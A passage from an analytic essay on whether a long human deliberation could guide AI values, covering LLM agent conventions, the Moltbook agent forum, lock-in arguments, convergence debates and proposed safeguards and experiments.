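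For evidence from real use, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They arranged 5.4 million concepts from the conversations in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. A score of 1 means the two concepts are unrelated, while 0.5 means a typical pair shares a branch of about 2,300 concepts.

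The diversity of concepts about morality, politics or religion fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward all three times the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. In an analysis that followed the most active users, the results for all six measures of diversity were in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

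A new version of a chatbot has not only learned from more recent users but also differs from the old one in many other ways. It may be better at some tasks, for example, which may lead people to ask it about different things. The topics people ask about are also a poor guide to what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The loop is plausible, and the experiments on persuasion support half of it, but nobody has yet shown that it locks in a belief among real people.

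### Communities of AI agents

AI agents can form conventions with no people involved. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play a naming game like the one Centola and colleagues had used with people. Each agent saw only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups soon settled on one name. As in the human groups, a committed minority could later overturn that choice, but how large the minority had to be varied widely between models.

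Some names won far more often than chance would predict, even when agents showed no preference for them before the game. The bias developed as the agents interacted. This makes the convergence test less useful for AI members. A hundred separate groups of agents might all reach the same conclusion because they run on the same model, and testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the reason.

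The largest attempt at an open community of agents is Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. Within days it had, by its own count, more than a million agents. Agents discussed consciousness, complained about their owners and founded a joke religion called Crustafarianism. Many onlookers thought a culture was forming by itself.

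Researchers soon found simpler explanations. The security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind some 1.5 million registered agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents running on a schedule from those that people were prompting, and traced none of the most famous episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that more than 90% of comments in the first few days received no reply.

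*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined whether Moltbook's agents influenced one another. The site's overall content stabilised quickly, but individual agents hardly adapted to those they talked to, and none had a lasting influence. In the naming game, by contrast, agents conformed readily, and those in the repeated music experiment followed others' choices more than people had. This may be because those experiments showed agents what others had chosen and made that information useful, while Moltbook gave them little shared memory and no task. Agents' behaviour seems to depend so much on the setting that neither result reliably predicts how they would act in a long deliberation.

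These records are also very short. The naming games lasted a number of rounds, and the Moltbook studies cover days or weeks. Wikipedia's dispute over neutrality and the complaints about its Croatian edition each lasted more than ten years. A study of Wikipedia's first month would have found neither an oligarchy nor a capture. A community of agents also faces a kind of turnover that no human community has had, because a developer can replace the model behind thousands of members overnight without changing their names or posting histories.

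## What does this imply for letting a long deliberation guide AI?

Unlike Wikipedia or Reddit, a long deliberation could be designed to find out what people should value, and its organisers could choose and pay its members. This might help them avoid some of the problems forums have had. But the deliberation's conclusions would also matter far more than the contents of an encyclopedia.

### What organisers could do better than a forum

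Forums mostly attract people who already like the subject or share the outlook. The organisers of a deliberation could instead pick members at random from the whole population, so that every group contained opposing views from the start. That would prevent much of the sorting that made the manosphere more extreme. If members also stayed to the end, the people who lost one dispute would still be there for the next, unlike those who lost Wikipedia's dispute over neutrality.

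A deliberation could realistically keep the same members for ten or twenty years, but not for MacAskill's 10,000, which would span some 400 generations. Members of the beer-review sites eventually stopped picking up new expressions, so a group without newcomers might also become set in its habits.

A longer discussion gives the effects of chance time to fade, as they partly did in the experiment with separate music charts, because people's own tastes pulled the charts back. Without such a pull, a group's view drifts like a random walk, and four times as much discussion typically takes it twice as far from where it began.

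Members with a guaranteed income would have less reason to favour the views of potential funders or employers, an incentive that may have influenced effective altruists. Secure conditions might also make changes of mind last longer. The Dallas voters' opinions mostly reverted after they went home, but members of a permanent deliberation wouldn't have to leave. They would still compete for one another's approval, however, which worries Wei Dai.

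A shared task may help too. When Macy and colleagues asked people to think about the reasons behind a position, early answers had less influence on later ones. But a shared task doesn't protect a group if its leaders can redefine the task. Croatian Wikipedia had the same task as every other edition, but its administrators decided that an encyclopedia should serve the nation.

AI could make a takeover harder to hide. Outsiders were slow to act on the Croatian edition partly because few of them could read it. Machine translation would let members of any group follow what happens in the others. But if everyone relies on the same model, they could all pick up the same slant.

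### What could go worse

Kharazian and colleagues concluded that valuable communities are more likely to be targets of capture. One small group thought it worth spending about ten years controlling an encyclopedia in a language with a few million speakers. A deliberation that directed the world's most powerful AI systems would attract governments, companies and religious movements with far more money and patience. Its risk of capture is therefore probably higher than the record of wikis suggests.

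Persuasion is also getting stronger. The r/Brexit users who kept posting hardly changed their positions, but they were arguing with other people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots moved opinions in a single conversation. Members of a future deliberation may be much easier to persuade than forum users were.

A deliberation that included everyone would also have no outsiders to rescue it from capture, as Croatian Wikipedia had.

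Finally, Wikipedia's editors can reverse almost any decision, however old, but people with advanced AI might be able to make a decision permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, a dominant institution run by such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. It could store many copies of those goals and use error correction to keep them intact. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, whose goals had not had time to drift, or brief many copies in different ways and take a majority vote.

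The vote would work well against random changes. If each of nine copies independently had a 10% chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted in fewer than 1 in 1,000 votes. The vote would fail if the same experience had misled all the copies. A very cautious institution could go further and forbid any line of philosophy that might change its values.

All these methods would preserve a mistake as reliably as a good decision. People corrected the music charts by continuing to choose songs. If an AI had frozen the ranking halfway through, the effects of early accidents would have become permanent.

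### Would people who reflect for longer agree?

Avoiding capture and drift would not be enough if people who reflect well still reach very different views. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is unlikely, even under fairly good conditions, that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. MacAskill says this even though he is one of the main proponents of the long reflection.

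Optimists can point out that nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and that many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them can hide deep differences. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support curing diseases. But if technology could redesign minds, the first might aim for endless bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second would see little point in that.

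People may also agree because they have barely begun to reflect. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be near each other, whichever way they went. After 100 miles they could be very far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture moral reflection as at least partly a random walk of this kind. In the earlier model, one group's shared view wandered while its members stayed together. Here, separate people or groups wander away from one another. If each takes independent random steps of typical size s along a single scale, the typical distance between two of them after n steps is

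s × √(2n)

or about 4.5 s after 10 steps and 45 s after 1,000.

This happens only if nothing pulls them back together. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect any pull to be weak, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they would probably seem very strange to most people, who might not want to act on them or even learn them. If there aren't, two people could correct every factual error and contradiction in their thinking and still disagree, because they started with different intuitions and different ideas about how to reflect. Even if both decided that only happiness matters, they would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences is the happiest.

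The walk is an illustration, not a measured result. The experiments with parallel groups give it mixed support, because the music charts partly corrected themselves but the political groups showed no sign of doing so.

Moral progress is another reason for optimism, though a limited one. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and given women equal rights. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people today judge the past by modern values, so history would look like progress to them almost whatever had happened. Some moral agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The victims of past wrongs also often campaigned to end them, but chickens can't campaign, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

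Better advice might not bring agreement either. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, in which chatbots changed people's opinions but left the gap between Democrats and Republicans as wide as before. A superintelligent AI could correct people's mistakes and find arguments that nobody had thought of, but people may choose an AI that shares their outlook, as politicians usually do with advisers. They may also ignore advice they dislike. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after centuries of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

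Even people who would agree under good conditions may never reach those conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the obstacles "blockers". One blocker is that false ideas sometimes spread better than true ones. In the worst case, almost anyone who considered an idea would adopt it and then stop looking for alternatives. Another blocker is that people lock in the most important decisions too early.

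### The case for patience, and Hanson's objection

Toby Ord is more hopeful. He explained why in comments on Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which argues that people need more than time to think. Dai lists human flaws, including being bad at philosophy without realising it, caring a great deal about status and being easy to manipulate. Ord was sympathetic, but pointed to about three thousand years of moral progress, often made in hard conditions by a few scattered people who were free to think. He thinks humanity should succeed if it removes the traps in which it could get stuck and allows enough time, ideally thousands of years.

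Moorhouse and MacAskill's point about judging the past by modern values applies to this argument too. Ord could fairly answer that the arguments against slavery were better than those for it, which people can check without assuming that everything modern is an improvement. It is harder to know whether the process that produced those arguments would continue in very different conditions. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* saw reason to expect different results from the same starting point, because someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern will understand both differently from someone who reads them in the other order, even with a perfect memory.

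In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argued that a long pause would require something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. Many small choices that people make for similar reasons can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would cost an enormous amount to reverse, and the government would have to prevent all such changes for centuries. Hanson also warned that people would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

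Ord calls part of this criticism a straw man, because he and MacAskill want to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling other star systems. That answers the complaint about small changes but not the worry that the pause might never end. Lodewijk found Wikipedia's editors reluctant to rethink old rules, which gives that worry some support.

*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits a further objection to Hanson and Felix Stocker. Nearly eliminating the risk of catastrophe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global government and space settlement, the very decisions people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. Wei Dai similarly doubts that humanity can be secure before it has dealt with its own flaws. Ord still thinks people should deal with the current dangers first, though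 he accepts that the idea of removing every trap before reflecting is a simplification. So whoever holds power at the start would in practice make some permanent choices before the deliberation had reached any conclusions.

### Planning for lasting disagreement

If people won't converge, a deliberation could aim for something other than agreement. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would come to agree. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and find it in Yudkowsky's proposal, among others. Mathematicians who replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines got different but consistent geometries, and Leibo and colleagues think a theory of AI safety can likewise do without convergence.

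They argue that societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, even though their members disagree about basic values. A person may obey a ruling they think is wrong because they accept the court's authority. For AI, they recommend four design principles:

- AI systems should know enough about a situation to behave appropriately in it.
- Communities should be able to adapt the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
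- AI systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval.
- Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over AI, an arrangement called polycentric governance.

The main danger, in their view, is that one person, AI or coalition gains overwhelming power. On this view, independent groups that still disagree after years of discussion haven't failed. The deliberation would have to produce rules for living with the disagreement that AI would follow.

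Wikipedia already divides authority in a similar way, because each edition largely governs itself. This kept the Croatian capture within one edition and left outsiders free to end it, but it also made them slow to act. Some choices can't be local, because if one community builds a superintelligence, everyone lives with the result. Leibo and colleagues accept a few widely shared limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, which they regard as practical rules that people defend rather than timeless truths. But communities that disagree about whether to add a new limit still need a way to decide.

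Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest a partial alternative, which is for groups with different values to trade. For example, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way, while those who want as much total happiness as possible take the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because such trades are possible, MacAskill now thinks that a future in which humanity survives would achieve 5–10% of its potential value on average, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. The arrangement depends on preventing threats, because a group could also gain by threatening to do something that another group finds horrifying.

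### Six safeguards

The most informative precaution would be to run several deliberations at once, assign people to them at random, keep the groups apart and compare their conclusions. Macy and colleagues' political groups showed that a single group's conclusion may depend heavily on chance. Adding groups makes it less likely that they all agree by coincidence. If each group chose between two answers at random, three groups would all agree a quarter of the time, and eight groups less than 1% of the time.

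Running separate groups is expensive, and a good argument found in one can't help the others until the isolation ends. The groups may also agree because they share a prejudice or use the same AI. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a trend toward moral agreement isn't enough to defend the existence of moral truths, and that anyone who appeals to such a trend needs an actual historical account of how the agreement came about. Organisers would therefore have to compare the groups' reasons as well as their conclusions, and give the groups AI models from different developers.

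They should also question the same people privately every few months, including those who leave. Without these records, turnover in membership can look like members changing their minds, as it did in the example forum. Members would have to give up time and privacy, and some might repeat old answers to seem consistent. The bigger objection is that hostile leaders could misuse a list of who believes what, given the report of fabricated user data on Croatian Wikipedia. An outside archive could hold the answers and release only totals, but members would have to trust it.

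Dissenters need protection because so many communities lost their dissenters. Rules could forbid expulsion for an opinion and require secret votes and a minority report with every conclusion. Something similar seems to work on a small scale, since private criticism gave minority views more weight in the Habermas Machine's statements. But these rules would also make it harder to remove members who argue in bad faith, and they could help a stubborn minority win by wearing everyone else down, as committed minorities did in the naming experiment. Dissenters should have a right to a hearing and a written reply, but they don't need a right to reopen the same question repeatedly.

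Term limits for administrators would address the tendency of large wikis to stop appointing new leaders. The evidence for them is indirect, because Shaw and Hill measured the decline in new appointments but did not test whether fixed terms prevent it. Term limits would also force out experienced administrators, and English Wikipedia already struggles to find enough. An organised group could get around the limits by taking turns in office, much as the Croatian administrators gave positions to their friends. Choosing some officers by lot would make that harder, but power might still pass to permanent staff, or to an AI with more information about past disputes than any officer had.

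The Croatian case is the best evidence for a right of appeal to an outside body. But appeals are slow, and outsiders may misunderstand the dispute or take control themselves. The unexplained bans on Serbian Wikipedia show why such a body should have to publish its reasons. Humanity has no outside body to appeal to, but the separate groups could hear appeals from one another. This would make the groups less independent, so an appeal should concern only how a group treated its members, not what it concluded.

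The last safeguard is to have AI act on the results in small steps that people can undo. An AI could apply a conclusion in one place for five years, after which the policy would end unless people renewed it. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested starting with changes that almost nobody considers unethical, such as ending poverty, and not pursuing any one set of values to the extreme. Wikipedia has long used reversible edits, and its experience gives some reason to expect that people will catch many mistakes this way. But acting in small steps takes longer, and the delay could lead to deaths if the conclusion was right.

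The main objection to small steps is that some actions don't have a small version. Nobody could recall self-copying probes once they had left for other stars. Small changes can also add up to a large one without people noticing. Those who have lived with the ninth step may approve the tenth, even if the people who took the first would have been appalled. Organisers could ask some of the original members to compare each step with the starting point as well as with the previous step. But those members' first reactions may be a poor guide, as Yudkowsky's example of Americans in 1800 suggests.

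### Who designs the safeguards?

Somebody has to choose the members, word the questions, pick the AI models and decide when the deliberation is over. Whoever does this could steer the outcome without breaking any rules, and perhaps without meaning to. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that different decision procedures can lead to very different futures. Under majority rule, for instance, a majority might ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. The result can also depend on when a group votes, because very rich people may bargain over different things from people who still lack necessities.

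Ord is wary of designing a formal structure, partly because it might make people more likely to get stuck. He notes that philosophy progressed for three thousand years without one. But groups with no formal design still have rules of some kind. Reddit's software gives power to whoever started a subreddit, and Croatian Wikipedia's lack of a blocking policy helped the administrators who blocked users. Leaving the structure to chance would probably favour whoever organised first.

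Designers could limit their own influence. Different teams could design different groups, so that one team's bias would show up as a difference between the groups. The designers could publish every rule before choosing members, and be ineligible to take part or hold office. Members could change the rules, but only after a delay long enough for opponents to notice. Someone would still have to appoint the design teams, and any rule for appointing them would also need someone to write it. Small, reversible steps are therefore especially valuable, because they limit what anyone could gain by taking control of the design.

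### Trying it in existing communities

Researchers could test some of these ideas on a modest scale now. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI researchers work as partners with online communities of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of members. Developers usually learn what people want by asking them to rate a model's answers. Zent and colleagues object that raters judge answers outside any real situation, often only once, and that the average of conflicting ratings may suit nobody. Community members know the setting, revise their standards over time and already have ways of settling disputes.

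Researchers would start from a community's existing rules and guides, so members wouldn't have to explain everything from scratch. Members would then discuss the AI's behavior wherever they normally discuss such things. As they used the AI, they would revise their rules, and researchers would update the model to match.

In one invented example, a mental health forum has a tool that removes every post on certain topics. Members can't agree on which topics are harmful, but they do agree to put a warning on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage people to harm themselves now. The researchers build that distinction into the tool. The members have agreed on what the tool should do without settling their underlying disagreement, which is close to what Leibo and colleagues recommend.

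Zent and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Some communities have no lasting goals or habit of discussion, and others are tired of researchers and must be free to refuse. Open discussion lets in people who want to corrupt the data. It can also amplify organisers and the most active members while leaving out those who only read. They answer the objection that researchers would be getting free labour by saying that taking part is work, which researchers should pay for where appropriate. They don't claim to remove a community's own biases, and they admit it would be hard to combine what different communities want into one general model.

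Treating written rules as a stand-in for members' views is the weakest part of the plan. A small number of early editors wrote most of English Wikipedia's central rules, many other communities copied their rules from elsewhere, and a captured community's rules would reflect the views of whoever captured it. A model that followed every revision would also adopt drift as well as improvements. Still, mistakes under the plan would be small, and members could complain about them. A few willing communities could try secret ballots or fixed terms for moderators, while similar communities carried on as before.

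### An experiment on deliberation itself

Existing communities can't show what would have happened if they had started again. An experiment could show this if it combined the music study's random assignment with several years of real discussion. Organisers might recruit 2,400 adults by lot in several countries and assign them at random to 12 communities of 200. Another 600 people would only answer questionnaires, to show how opinion was changing outside the communities.

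Each community would spend three years writing down its principles and deciding how to divide a yearly charitable fund between, say, poor people today, farm animals and future generations. Real money would give members a reason to care, and perhaps to scheme. Four communities would make their own rules. Four would start with secret ballots, fixed terms and protection for dissenters. The other four would have the same safeguards and an AI mediator, with a different model in each. With so few communities of each kind, the experiment could detect only large effects of the safeguards.

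Every six months, all participants, including those who had left, would answer questions in private. Some questions would specify the facts, for example by asking how to divide the money if a project had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion lives. A change in someone's answer would then be better evidence that their values had changed than a change in priorities is in surveys of effective altruists. To see whether norms change in response to evidence, organisers could include questions on which a large study was due to report during the three years.

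The main comparison would be between the communities' average answers. If individual answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the averages of random groups of 200 would have a standard deviation of 25/√200, or about 1.8 points, before any discussion. If all 12 averages later rose by about 15 points and stayed that close together, while the questionnaire-only group's average didn't change, discussion would have moved the communities in the same direction. If the averages instead spread out until their standard deviation was 10 points, a single deliberation would be a poor guide, because its result would depend heavily on which community someone happened to join.

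Two more communities could be used to test capture. Their members would agree beforehand that an organised team might try to take over, which would avoid the deception that discredited the ChangeMyView experiment. At two hours a week and $20 an hour, paying the members of all 14 communities for three years would cost about $17 million. Three years is still too short to rule out a takeover as slow as the Croatian one, and members who have been warned may be unusually alert.

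After three years, the communities would exchange their best arguments and keep talking for another six months. If their conclusions then converged, many of the differences probably came from arguments that some groups had missed, and Ord's patience would look more justified. They might also converge because members deferred to the majority, so organisers should share the arguments before revealing how many communities accepted them. If the communities understood one another's arguments and still disagreed, further discussion would be less likely to help, and they could use the remaining time to negotiate a division of the fund that all could accept.
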